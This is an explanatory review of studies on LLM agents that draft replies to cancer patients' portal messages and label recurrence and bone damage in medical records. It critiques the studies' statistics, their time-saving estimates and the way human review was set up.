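# LLM agents that draft patient messages and label outcomes in medical records: human review and comparison with clinical teams

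## How patient messages and outcome records are handled, and where an LLM agent comes in

Hospitals have begun using large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for two jobs that require a lot of reading. They draft replies to the messages patients send their care team online, and they go through patients' charts to record outcomes, such as whether a cancer came back. Both jobs depend on the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital patient record. In the United States, the EHR often runs on software from Epic, which NYU Langone Health describes as the country's largest vendor of such systems. A person usually checks what the model produces. How useful this check is depends on who does it, what they can see, and what happens if they miss something.

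### From the portal to the reply

Questions that patients type into the patient portal, a website or app connected to their record, go to the in-basket, the inbox in Epic where clinical staff read and answer them. Patients may well think they are writing to their doctor. *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal* (Quinn, Caine and Petrovskaya, 2025) found that the portal at an Alberta cancer centre gave patients this impression, although physicians there had no duty to check the messages. The centre had created the post of "in-basket management" nurse to read, sort and answer them. One nurse said in an interview that many questions were beyond what nurses could address, adding, "Yet we're the ones assigned to address everything that comes in."

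At the Mayo Clinic, a message typically goes first to a nurse, then to a nurse practitioner or other advanced practice provider (a non-physician clinician with more training and authority than a staff nurse), and last to a physician. In *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages*, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2024) asked nurses to review 158 messages from prostate cancer patients. The nurses could answer 68 and would have passed on the other 90. They estimated spending 8.83 minutes on a message they would pass on and 5.54 minutes on one they could answer, because a nurse has to look through the chart before deciding that someone else should handle the question. The patients had waited a median of 11.73 hours for the actual reply, and the mean was about twice that because a few waited much longer.

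Primary care at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, works in a similar way. Nurses, medical assistants and administrative staff screen messages addressed "To the Office of" a named physician, then answer or forward them. In *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues (2025) examined 1.27 million message threads from 2021. The named physician wrote back in 33.4% of threads from White patients, 29.0% from Black patients and 26.0% from Hispanic patients.

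Who answers patient messages depends partly on how a clinic is staffed. *Barriers and Enablers to Asynchronous Secure Messaging Use* reports that surgeons in Ontario had an average of 0.4 messages a month to answer because nurses took most of them, while rheumatologists, who had no regular nurse on messages, sent an average of 12.6 a month. When a model is compared with "the clinical team", the human reply might therefore come from a physician with the chart open or from an assistant between two phone calls. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the replies in their sample were probably not the team's best work.

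The number of patient messages has also grown fast. In June 2026 Jane Long and colleagues published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* that drew on Epic Cosmos, a pooled database of records from more than 2,000 hospitals. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports that patients in the study with an active record wrote an average of 0.99 messages in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153%. Among those who wrote at all, the average rose from 2.2 to 5.4. Office visits rose 17% over the same years and telephone calls fell only 6%, so the messages almost entirely added to the existing work. Staff also wrote 24% more messages per patient, according to Healthcare Dive.

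Insurers pay for little of the work of answering patient messages. Medicare's billing codes for portal messages apply only when a message involves a medical decision and takes more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The review also cites a study of more than 1,700 physicians that linked requests for medical advice to significantly more after-hours work. This workload helps explain why hospitals wanted help with drafting. Of the 366 messaging studies in the review, 35 deal with drafts by generative AI, and all 35 date from 2023 or later.

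### From the chart to the registry

The second job, recording outcomes, takes more steps, and its results are much less visible. *How Cancer Registries Work*, a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, follows an invented patient, Jennifer, whose mammogram shows a tumour. After she has surgery and chemotherapy, a cancer registrar at the hospital reads her chart, enters the tumour and its treatment in standard codes, and asks her doctors about anything missing. The hospital sends the entry to the state's central registry. Once a year, most state registries send their data, without names, to the CDC, which combines them with other federal data to produce national statistics.

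Many registries record a patient like Jennifer only through her first course of treatment. The National Cancer Institute's SEER program, which covers about 48% of the US population, has concentrated on the first diagnosis and first treatment and left out recurrence, according to *Incorporating Breast Cancer Recurrence Events Into Population-Based Cancer Registries Using Medical Claims*. Some hospital registries do follow patients further. If Jennifer's cancer returns after four years, her medical record will often have no field for recording the recurrence. According to Hoelzle, Brandt and colleagues (2026) in *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence*, a reader has to infer recurrence from radiology reports, pathology findings, operative notes and physicians' assessments spread over months or years.

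The human abstractor turns those records into a code. KCR's *Type of First Recurrence*, an instruction page from the Kentucky Cancer Registry, describes a two-character field for this code. Code 70 means that the patient has never been free of disease. Code 00 means that the patient is disease-free, and the registrar has to keep following the patient until a recurrence. Such an entry is an outcome label, a structured statement of whether something happened to a patient.

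Producing these labels is slow. Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, report that registrars handle hundreds of cases a year at several hours each, and that research-ready state data can take up to three years to appear. Patients in their study, at the University of North Carolina's hospitals, had a median of 202 clinical reports each. Where a registry does not collect recurrence, as in the Canadian province of Manitoba, researchers read the charts themselves. They need several abstractors to finish in a reasonable time, and using several can introduce errors and bias, according to *Evaluation of algorithms using administrative health and structured electronic medical record data*.

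Health officials use registries to see which groups get which cancers, and to plan and evaluate prevention, according to the National Cancer Institute. Researchers use recurrence labels more narrowly, to compare treatments. Most women with breast cancer now survive it, so researchers can learn little from deaths alone about which treatment works better. *Validation of primary and outcome data quality*, a study of a Swedish registry, treats survival without recurrence as an important stand-in for long-term prognosis.

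### Fixed packets and agents

An LLM can be added to either path as a drafting tool or as an agent. A drafting tool receives only the data its designers selected in advance, which might include the patient's message, the medication list and the latest visit note. An LLM agent chooses which functions to call, such as one that fetches pathology reports, and uses the results to decide whether to fetch more. RadOnc-GPT, the Mayo Clinic's system for radiation oncology, is an agent. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes it calling functions to retrieve chart data and returning a structured summary in 10 to 30 seconds per patient.

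In their labelling experiment, Fuchs and colleagues gave their models a fixed packet of five types of report, dated from 60 days before diagnosis to 365 days after it. This cut the median from 202 reports to 39. The packet suited their purpose because they wanted details of the diagnosis and first treatment. Even a better model couldn't use the same packet to identify Jennifer's recurrence in year four, because it would contain no reports from that year.

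A fixed packet has the same gap for every patient, so a reviewer can learn where it is. An agent can retrieve records from year four, but it may do so for one patient and not the next, and the finished text may not show the difference. To check an agent's work, a reviewer therefore needs a list of what it retrieved as well as what it wrote.

### Four levels of write access

A system's read access is separate from its write access, which can usefully be divided into four levels according to what the system may change without a person's approval.

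| Level | Patient message | Outcome label | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes text | A reply appears on screen for a nurse to copy or ignore | A suggested code appears beside the notes | Nothing enters the record |
| Saves a draft | An unsent reply waits in the in-basket | A provisional code waits for sign-off | The draft stays a draft |
| Acts unless stopped | The reply goes out after an hour unless someone cancels it | The code becomes final after a week unless a registrar objects | The output takes effect |
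| Acts, with later audit | The reply goes out at once and staff check a sample afterwards | The code becomes final at once and staff re-read a sample | The output has already taken effect |

The biggest change comes between the second level and the third. Up to the second level, a busy or absent reviewer causes delay, but from the third level on, errors can get through without review. Epic's built-in draft tool is at one of the safer, lower levels because a clinician has to send the reply.

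That safety depends on the clinician reading the draft properly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. A clinician might approve a statement that the chart contradicts, or overlook a problem because the draft left it out. Hao and colleagues write that a drafting system turns clinicians from "Experts" into "Judges". A clinician who starts from a fluent, finished answer has less reason to open the chart than one who starts from an empty reply box. If a nurse sends every draft unread, the system is in effect operating at the fourth level without the audit that level includes.

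How much write access is acceptable also depends on the kind of harm an error can cause. A wrong message affects one patient and may cause harm within hours, for example if it tells a man with new bleeding after radiotherapy that he can wait for his next appointment. But he knows what he was told and can write back or call, and the next clinician to open the thread may notice the mistake.

A wrong label causes no immediate harm, and the patient will probably never see it, but it gets copied into the state registry and used in other people's studies. By the time it reaches the national file, the patient's name has been removed, which makes the error harder to trace. A correction in next year's file doesn't fix papers already published. The direction of the errors matters more than their number. Suppose two treatments each have 100 patients and 20 recurrences. If the labeller misses five recurrences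 in one group, perhaps because those patients had their follow-up scans at another hospital, the recorded rates are 15% and 20%, and one treatment looks better for no medical reason.

This contrast has exceptions. A reply stays in the chart, where later clinicians may rely on it, and a label that a hospital uses to find clinical trial candidates can quickly affect a single patient.

### How to read the scores

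Studies of labelling usually score the model against a baseline label, the one that human chart review produced earlier. Imagine 100 patients, of whom 20 had a recurrence according to the baseline:

| | Baseline: recurrence | Baseline: no recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Model: recurrence | 18 | 6 |
| Model: no recurrence | 2 | 74 |

Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that are right (18 of 24, or 75%). Recall is the share of real recurrences that the model found (18 of 20, or 90%). Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right (92 of 100). Accuracy is misleadingly high when the event is rare. A program that always answered "no recurrence" would have 80% accuracy here but zero recall. Many papers therefore report the F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, or about 82% here.

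All of these figures depend on how a correct answer is defined. Fuchs and colleagues asked 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, for dates of diagnosis and first treatment. The best model matched the registry's exact date about 55% of the time, and came within 30 days of it about 85% of the time.

They also depend on the baseline, which can itself be wrong. Hoelzle and colleagues ran an open LLM on lung cancer records and counted 134 cases in which it reported a recurrence that the registry did not confirm. Expert review reclassified 47.8% of them as real recurrences that the registry had missed. Deciding which is right when model and baseline disagree is called adjudication. In the example, if an expert found that three of the six false alarms were real recurrences, precision would rise from 75% to 87.5% and accuracy from 92% to 95%, though the model had not changed. Reviewing only disagreements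 can raise the model's measured accuracy but never lower it, because the expert doesn't see cases where model and baseline made the same mistake.

A patient's message has no single correct reply, so researchers ask clinicians to rate replies. In a blinded rating, the clinicians don't know who or what wrote each one. Hao and colleagues shuffled 158 human replies with 158 from the model and hid the source. Raters who know how chatbots write may still guess the source from the style.

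Two raters may also judge the same reply differently. Suppose two nurses judge 100 replies, each finds 90 acceptable, and they agree on 88 of the 100. Two people who each accepted 90% at random would agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The two physicians who scored all the replies for Hao and colleagues reached kappas between 0.21 and 0.32, depending on which quality they were rating. These values are low partly because nearly every reply got a four or a five. They also mean that a difference of a tenth of a point between model and clinicians is weak evidence that either writes better replies.

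## Replies to prostate cancer messages: RadOnc-GPT and the Mayo Clinic team

Hao and colleagues compared RadOnc-GPT's replies to prostate cancer messages with the replies the Mayo Clinic team had sent. They posted a preprint in September 2024 and published a journal version in March 2025. In both versions, they describe the agent's replies as comparable to the team's in completeness and correctness, and estimate that drafts would save nurses 5.2 minutes per message and clinicians 2.4 minutes. The claim about correctness is doubtful, and the estimate of time saved leaves out the time it takes to check a draft.

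### How RadOnc-GPT wrote a reply

For this study, RadOnc-GPT ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It could read two databases, Epic and Aria (which holds radiotherapy records). To retrieve data, the model specified a patient and a type of data, and the software added the result to the conversation.

For each message, the model first fetched the patient's demographics, including age, preferred language and attending physician. It then fetched the treatment details (the dose prescribed and delivered, the number of sessions and the technique), the diagnosis with its stage and onset date, and finally the clinical notes in date order. Hao and colleagues restarted the system before every message so that nothing from one patient could carry over into the reply to the next.

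The prompt listed these four types of data, so the model's input was nearly fixed. The prompt also barred the model from opening the in-basket messages. This presumably kept it from finding the team's reply, but it also hid any earlier messages from the patient.

In the rest of the prompt, Hao and colleagues told the model to make recommendations as the patient's attending physician would, to prefer over-the-counter medicines where appropriate, and to sign off as the attending physician. They told it that the physician would approve the reply, and that it should not suggest that the patient contact their provider, "since you are acting as their provider". Before writing the reply, the model had to reason step by step and state whether the message contained enough information. If it didn't, the reply should ask the patient for more. They also told the model to write for a reader with a high-school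 education.

The ban on mentioning the provider may have removed a useful safeguard. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) worked with 13 primary care physicians and nurses to identify what good replies contain. One of their eight themes is a backup plan, such as telling a patient to call the triage line if they feel dizzy. A model writing as the provider may be less likely to include such a plan.

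Hao and colleagues generated replies to old messages and sent none of them. The prompt mentioned a physician's approval, but no physician in the study read a draft and decided whether to send it.

### The blinded grading

The messages came from 90 patients whose prostate cancer had not spread. Hao and colleagues included only requests for medical advice, in exchanges of one question and one relevant reply, which left 158 exchanges. Side effects, medication and radiation treatment were the most common topics. The selection excludes conversations in which a nurse asks a follow-up question and the patient adds a symptom, and these are likely to include some of the harder cases.

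Two residents, each with three years' experience, scored all 316 shuffled replies from 1 to 5 on four qualities. A chief resident gave a third opinion on the 41 replies for which their scores differed by more than one point, and a board-certified radiation oncologist settled two that remained in dispute. Graders could look up the patient's chart but did not have to, so a high mark for correctness may sometimes mean only that the reply sounded right.

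| Quality | RadOnc-GPT | Care team | Difference | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 4.65 | −0.09 | −0.26 to 0.08 |
| Correctness | 4.33 | 4.69 | −0.36 | −0.55 to −0.17 |
| Clarity | 4.91 | 4.90 | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |
| Empathy | 4.71 | 4.52 | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.34 |

The intervals in the last column are a rough calculation from the preprint's averages and standard deviations, not figures it reports. The calculation treats the replies as independent, although each message had two replies and some patients wrote more than once.

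### Were the replies comparable?

The agent scored 0.36 lower than the team on correctness, the largest gap in the table. The preprint's abstract describes the two as "comparable" on correctness, but describes the agent as having "slightly outperformed" the team on clarity, where it scored 0.01 higher, and on empathy, where it scored 0.19 higher.

According to the preprint's appendix, the p-values printed under these scores compare the two residents with each other, although readers could easily take them as comparing the agent with the team. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none. The values are below 0.01 for completeness and empathy and above 0.05 for correctness and clarity. The result for correctness means only that the two residents marked it about equally strictly. The preprint does not test the agent against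 the team on the clinicians' scores.

Even a proper test that found no significant difference would not have shown that the replies were equally good, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. To show equivalence, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would accept, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. Hao and colleagues set no such limit. With a limit of half a point, the rough intervals above would support equivalence for completeness, clarity and empathy, but not for correctness.

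The agent's correctness scores also varied more, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 1.05, against 0.67 for the team. Together with the agent's lower average, this suggests that more of its replies were seriously wrong. Those replies matter more for safety than the average across all 158, because each patient receives a single reply.

For the journal version, Hao and colleagues added a third resident, and the team now averaged higher on clarity too, which left the agent ahead only on empathy. They also asked the graders why they had marked some replies as unusable. In one example, a patient had difficulty urinating, and the agent gave him generic advice. The grader pointed out that he was at risk of urinary retention, an inability to empty the bladder, which would require a catheter in the emergency department. Another patient had recurring bladder spasms,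 and the agent recommended continuing antibiotics that had already failed to bring lasting relief. A third reported a rash, and the grader wanted a photograph, which the system could not have read.

In several of these cases, the right advice was to see a clinician. One patient needed to know about the emergency department, the patient with the rash probably needed an examination, and according to one grader another patient needed a workup by his primary care provider. The prompt included an instruction to behave as the provider and not to send patients to one. This instruction may have contributed to the mistakes, though Hao and colleagues do not make this connection, and GPT-4o might have made the same mistakes under a different prompt. A simple test would be to remove the instruction and run the same messages again.

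A later paper on the same messages, *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026), describes two trial rounds before the main grading. In the first, two of the residents compared 30 pairs of replies with the source of each reply shown. This weakens the blinding, because they had already seen how the agent writes when they graded the full set. The journal version acknowledges that graders may have guessed the source from the tone.

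The graders also changed the list of qualities during the trial rounds. They replaced trustworthiness with empathy because they found that they could not judge trustworthiness from a patient's point of view. Revising a rubric before the main test is acceptable, but empathy was the only quality on which the agent clearly won, and trustworthiness might have given a different result.

The clinicians also agreed least about empathy. In the main round, which had three graders, agreement was 0.53 for empathy and 0.81 for correctness, where 1 is perfect. The two residents in the preprint had low kappas for every quality, but standard kappa treats scores of four and five as a complete disagreement. On a measure that gives partial credit for close scores, they too agreed most about correctness, so the team's lead in correctness is the most reliable of the four results.

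The team's replies were also judged to need less editing, which was the study's most practical measure for a drafting tool. Fewer of the agent's replies were ready to send without editing, and more needed major editing or were unusable.

### The time saving

Hao and colleagues did not time anyone. The clinicians estimated how long they would need to answer each message, and the average was 3.60 minutes. The nurses' average was 6.39 minutes. For the time needed with a draft, the preprint counts only reading. At 175 words a minute, the patient's message takes 0.51 minutes and the agent's reply 0.68, or 1.19 together. The savings follow by subtraction:

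- clinicians: 3.60 − 1.19 = 2.41 minutes
- nurses: 6.39 − 1.19 = 5.20 minutes

The calculation thus assumes that a clinician reads the draft once and sends it, with no time spent opening the chart, correcting a sentence or starting again when the draft is unusable. The journal version notes that clinicians would need time to check facts and move between systems, but keeps the same figures. If checking and editing took three minutes, a nurse would still save 2.2 minutes per message, while a clinician would spend 0.6 minutes more.

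The estimated saving is accurate for clinicians who trust the draft completely and skip the check, but hospitals have the most reason to worry about these reviewers.

The nurses' figure is also weak because a nurse who cannot answer a question is poorly placed to approve someone else's answer to it. Drafts for the 90 messages that the nurses would have passed on would therefore still have to go to a clinician. If drafts save nurses time only on the 68 messages they could answer, which they expected to take 5.54 minutes each, the saving is 4.35 minutes on each of those, or about 1.9 minutes per message across all 158. This estimate still assumes that checking a draft takes no time.

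The nurses' average times are also inconsistent. Averages of 5.54 minutes for 68 messages and 8.83 minutes for 90 give an overall average of 7.41 minutes, but the preprint reports 6.39 and does not explain the difference.

The savings also depend on who approves the replies. The prompt stated that the attending physician would approve every reply, but the largest estimated savings are based on approval by a nurse. If physicians had to approve every reply, they would take on the 68 messages that nurses can now finish by themselves, and the nurses would save time partly because work had moved to more expensive staff.

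Hao and colleagues estimate that the time saved would be worth $2.28 million over 365 days. They assume 1,000 requests for medical advice a day across the Mayo Clinic, 5.2 minutes saved on each, and a nurse's time at $72 an hour. The calculation applies estimates by four nurses in prostate cancer care to every department of the clinic.

In a later review from the same research group, Ding and colleagues report the estimated 3.6 and 6.4 minutes as the average times staff actually took to draft responses. They conclude that drafting by LLM can bring "meaningful efficiency gains". That may be true, but the RadOnc-GPT study can't establish it.

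Faster writing alone would also do little to shorten patients' waits, because someone still has to get to each draft and read it. The median wait was almost 12 hours, and staff expected to write a reply in minutes, so nearly all of the wait was time in the queue.

### Language models as graders

Reading 316 replies is slow work for clinicians, and a hospital that wanted to monitor drafts continuously would need many more gradings than that. Hao and colleagues therefore gave the same replies, the same rubric and access to the record to GPT-4o and to Google's Gemini. Adding up the four qualities gives a score out of 20:

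| Grader | RadOnc-GPT | Care team |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 18.47 | 18.75 |
| GPT-4o | 17.70 | 15.83 |
| Gemini | 15.05 | 13.14 |

The clinicians who graded the replies slightly preferred the Mayo Clinic team's, while both grading models preferred RadOnc-GPT's by almost two points. For correctness alone, GPT-4o gave the agent 4.89 and the team 4.72, while the clinicians gave them 4.32 and 4.69. GPT-4o had also written the agent's replies, and it rated them as nearly faultless even though clinicians had found serious errors in the set.

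Hao and colleagues later added GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 as evaluators and interpreted the pattern as a bias towards text written by LLMs. Gemini and Llama also favoured the agent, so a preference for their own model family cannot be the whole explanation. The agent's replies may simply score well against a rubric because their structure is polished and regular. GPT-4 preferred the agent according to the paper's text, but a figure caption lists scores of 19.45 for the team and 17.7 for the agent.

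No expert reviewed the individual replies on which models and clinicians disagreed, so the clinicians may have been wrong in some cases. Still, the disagreements were consistently in the same direction, which is a reason for caution. If a hospital used one of these models to choose which drafts a nurse should review closely, the model would probably approve the kind of reply that the clinicians rejected. Newer models may grade better, but a hospital would need to compare them with clinicians on its own messages before relying on them.

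### The New York comparison

Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024) ran a similar blinded comparison at New York University in the autumn of 2023, reported in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*. They tested Epic's built-in drafting tool, which used GPT-4. The tool sorts a message by type, then adds the data chosen for that type, such as recent results for a question about a laboratory test or the medication list for a refill. Staff at the clinics could not yet see the drafts, so the model did not influence the human replies in the study.

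Sixteen primary care physicians rated 344 pairs, each consisting of a patient's message and one reply. GPT-4 had written 175 of the replies and staff the other 169. The physicians had volunteered in response to an email sent to 1,189 addresses, and such volunteers may be unusually interested in AI. NYU Langone's announcement describes the pairs as 344 pairs of AI and human replies, which would have meant 688 replies.

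On a five-point scale, the physicians rated the information quality of the GPT-4 drafts 3.53 and that of the staff replies 3.41, a difference that was not statistically significant. They rated communication style 3.70 for the drafts and 3.38 for the staff replies, a significant difference. They would rather have started from the existing text than from a blank page for 69% of the GPT-4 drafts and 65% of the staff replies.

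These results support "no clear difference in information" better than "equally accurate", the announcement's wording. The same rough calculation as for the Mayo scores gives an interval from 0.15 points worse than staff to 0.39 points better. The raters also barely agreed. For pairs that more than one physician rated, agreement was 0.11 for information, 0.09 for style and 0.01 for usability, where zero means that one physician's rating does not help predict another's. Small and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for differences between raters. They concluded that physicians disagree about what makes a good draft and that a useful tool would have to adapt to each of them.

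The choice of messages is a larger problem. Small and colleagues reviewed 576 messages and excluded 199, about a third, because a rater would have needed outside information, such as a laboratory value or the name of a drug, to judge the reply. This made the rating feasible but removed many of the messages in which a draft could contradict the chart. The Mayo graders were free to open the record.

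GPT-4 and the staff tended to fail in different ways. Among replies rated poorly for information, 24 of the 39 staff replies were incomplete, compared with 11 of the 33 GPT-4 drafts. The drafts were more often irrelevant (10 of 33, compared with 5 of 39). Raters complained that some staff replies were unresponsive or rude, and that some drafts were insensitive to clinical urgency. The complaint about urgency resembles the Mayo case of the patient at risk of urinary retention. A warm reply that treats an emergency as routine is more dangerous than a curt one, because its tone and length give the patient no reason to doubt it.

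The model again did best on empathy. The announcement's claim that AI replies were more than twice as likely to be considered empathetic (37.2% to 16.5%) applies only to replies that the raters had already judged usable.

In both studies, physicians rated the replies for clarity and empathy, although the replies were meant for patients. The human replies at both hospitals were easier to read according to readability formulas, which use measures such as word and sentence length. In New York, the drafts required about an eighth-grade reading level, and the staff's replies required between a sixth- and seventh-grade level. The Mayo residents still rated the agent and the team almost equal on clarity, perhaps because people with medical degrees don't notice the difference in readability.

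### What a fair human comparator would be

Both comparisons used replies that the clinics had actually sent to patients, and some were poor. In New York, physicians judged 35% of the staff's replies to be no better a starting point than a blank page. At the Mayo Clinic, a grader who preferred the team's reply in one case still objected to its advice to take ibuprofen, because the patient had new and worrying urinary symptoms. An agent that matches such replies meets the standard of ordinary practice, which is lower than the standard of good care.

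The record can also make the human replies look worse than they were. Hao and colleagues found that the team often scored low on completeness because it dealt with the most urgent question first or asked the patient to call. A nurse may have settled everything during that call, but the data don't include it. In New York, the human replies scored lower on communication style because of the physicians' replies, and Small and colleagues suggest that physicians may have been answering the harder messages.

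Studies differ in which clinicians' replies they compare with AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of drafts for patient messages. In one, clinicians preferred dermatologists' real replies to those of GPT-3.5 and rated them higher even on empathy. In another, raters found no significant difference in accuracy between AI answers and those that plastic surgeons and their colleagues wrote for the study. A summary that AI "matches clinicians" therefore combines comparisons with specialists writing for a research project and with nurses answering inbox messages.

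Seegmiller and colleagues built both kinds of comparator. One set holds 300 replies that 196 clinicians had sent through the portal. For another, four paid clinicians wrote 300 replies without the usual time pressure, following a list of what a good reply should contain. The real replies averaged 55 words and the paid ones 53, but the real replies varied much more in length, from a few words to very long answers, with a standard deviation of 78 words compared with 32.

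The right comparison depends on what the hospital is deciding. If it is considering sending some drafts without a clinician reading them first, they should be at least as good as replies from a competent clinician who has the chart open and enough time. If they only matched rushed replies, the hospital would be automating the errors in those replies. If it wants to know whether patients would be better served than they are today, the drafts should be compared with real replies, provided researchers also count waiting time and telephone calls.

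When hospitals require a clinician to review drafts, the patient receives an edited draft instead of a reply that the same clinician would have written from scratch. Neither of the decisions above describes this practice, and neither the Mayo study nor the New York one compared these two kinds of reply. Hu and colleagues list a small simulated study that came closer, with 21 questions about the retina. Answers that specialists wrote with GPT-4's help scored higher for quality than those from specialists alone or models alone. The result is encouraging, but specialists answering 21 questions for a study probably read more carefully than a nurse with a full in-basket, and a reviewer who is short of time may miss errors that the draft introduces.

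The age of the models also limits both comparisons. The New York drafts came from GPT-4 in 2023 and the Mayo replies from GPT-4o in 2024. Models have gone through several generations since, so the scores cannot establish how a current model would compare with a clinical team. Newer work does not always fill this gap. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on Mayo messages but left clinicians' replies out of the ratings.

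A new comparison would also need more messages. If one reply in a hundred contained an error that could seriously harm the patient, a sample of 158 would include one or two such replies on average, and about one sample in five would include none. Even with careful grading, a study of that size would probably not detect that an agent made twice as many dangerous errors as the team.

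## Labelling cancer recurrence and bone damage: RadOnc-GPT and human chart review

An outcome label has, in principle, one right answer, unlike a reply to a patient. In a 2025 test, Mayo Clinic researchers used RadOnc-GPT, again running on GPT-4o, to label whether cancer had come back or radiotherapy had destroyed part of the jawbone in 395 patients. The agent's labels matched the clinic's existing labels from human chart review for 87.8% of patients. After experts had ruled on the mismatches, the researchers put the agent's accuracy at 95.4% and attributed most of the mismatches to errors in the existing labels.

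The agent found real mistakes in the clinic's data, and this may be its best use. Its accuracy figure is less well supported, because the published counts contradict each other and nobody re-read the 347 charts on which the agent and the baseline agreed.

### How the agent reads a chart

As in the message study, the agent fetches data through approved functions, each limited to one kind of data about one patient. After each result, it decides whether it needs more data. The software trims long histories to fit what the model can process. At the end, the model writes its reasoning, followed by a short block of structured text, and a program gathers these blocks into a table.

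The listed functions for patient data can only read it. The researchers received the labels as files, and nothing was written to the live record, so this study falls at the lowest of the four levels of write access.

For recurrence, the researchers fixed most of the route in the prompt. They began with the National Cancer Institute's definition, under which a cancer has recurred if it returns after a period in which doctors could not detect it. An unrelated new tumour does not count. The agent then went through five steps:

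1. It fetched the patient's diagnoses and treatment details and noted when the first course of treatment ended.
2. It decided whether it needed urology notes (for prostate cancer) or ear, nose and throat notes (for head and neck cancer).
3. It fetched those notes together with the radiation oncology, pathology and radiology records, all dated from the end of the first course onwards.
4. It summarised each set of records and built a timeline of the disease.
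5. It wrote the most plausible argument that the cancer had recurred and the most plausible argument that it had not, weighed the two, and answered yes or no.

The agent therefore chose only which specialist's notes to open and from what date. The date cut-off keeps out irrelevant reports, but it could also hide the event the agent is looking for. Many men with prostate cancer have surgery first and receive radiotherapy only when the cancer returns. If that radiotherapy is the earliest course on file, the reports that first showed the recurrence fall before the cut-off, and the agent has to find it in later notes that repeat the history. Medical oncology notes are not on the list, although a patient whose cancer has spread may mostly see a medical oncologist.

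The second condition, osteoradionecrosis, is the death of bone after radiation. In the jaw, it can appear years after treatment. The definition in the prompt requires exposed bone for at least three months, evidence of dead bone, and no tumour at the site, though it also allows for dead bone that shows on a scan under intact tissue. The agent listed the evidence for and against each of three stages of severity, then answered with a stage, or with zero if it found no sign of the condition. The description of stage 1 includes exposed bone but not the three-month minimum, so the agent could have given a stage to a patient who did not yet meet the definition.

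The agent also had to report how many records it had retrieved for the jaw question. A reviewer could treat a low number as a rough warning, because a verdict of "no damage" is less reliable when it is based on ten records than on 115.

The system took 10 to 20 seconds per patient and handled four patients at a time. For comparison, Cao, Lloyd and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Institutional Validation of a novel LLM-Based Cardiac Event Extraction framework* that people took two hours per patient to look for heart problems in the charts of cancer patients, while their LLM system took 20 to 42 seconds.

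### Copying fields and judging outcomes

The Mayo researchers first checked whether the agent could retrieve simple facts. They asked it for the demographic details of 500 patients and, for each course of radiotherapy, the identifier, diagnosis codes, delivered plans and type of radiation. It got the demographic details right for all 500 patients and the treatment details right for 497.

This part of the study tested copying rather than judgment, since an ordinary database query could return the same fields. It was still useful because it showed early on that the model sometimes cut off part of a course identifier that began with a number, and the researchers corrected this before moving on to harder questions. They concluded that the agent "flawlessly" reproduces structured data, but the treatment details were wrong for three patients.

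Extracting facts from doctors' notes falls between copying data and judging outcomes. In *RadOnc-GPT (gpt-4o) versus human data extraction for prostate cancer clinical research*, Namazi, Borras Osorio and colleagues compared the agent with a human annotator on 382 patients. The agent matched the annotator on the aim of treatment for 99.7% of patients and on the Gleason score, a grade of how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope, for 98.4%. The study treated the annotator's answers as correct, so where the annotator had made a mistake, a correct answer from the agent counted as an error.

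In the outcome study, the researchers tried to avoid this by sending every mismatch to an expert, one for each group of patients.

| Task | Patients | Positive in baseline | Mismatches | Accuracy before adjudication | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw damage | 233 | 34 | 36 | 84.5% | 95.2% |
| Prostate cancer recurrence | 80 | 40 | 6 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Head and neck cancer recurrence | 82 | 48 | 6 | 92.7% | 96.3% |
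| All | 395 | 122 | 48 | 87.8% | 95.4% |

Of the 48 mismatches, 36 concerned the jaw, and in 32 of these the agent had reported damage where the baseline had none. The experts sided with the agent in most of these cases, and its precision for the jaw, the share of its positive labels counted as correct, rose from 48.4% to 81.4%. In five mismatches, four of them about the jaw, the experts found too little evidence to decide. The researchers dropped these five from the later figures, which leaves 390 patients.

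### Two sets of counts

The researchers attribute 30 of the 48 mismatches to baseline errors and 13 to the agent in their text, but their results table implies a different split. In the table, the agent's correct labels rise from 347 before adjudication to 372 after it, so the experts overturned 25 baseline labels. The other 18 of the 390 labels are errors by the agent.

The table and the text differ by five agent errors, and in each task the difference equals the number of undecided cases. For jaw bone damage, the table lists 11 errors, while the text gives seven errors and four undecided cases. For head and neck recurrence, the table lists three errors, and the text gives two errors and one undecided case. For prostate cancer, which had no undecided cases, both give four errors. The researchers most likely removed the undecided cases from the total but still counted them as agent errors.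 If so, the agent did better than reported, with 377 of 390 labels correct (96.7%). But the table could be right and the text wrong.

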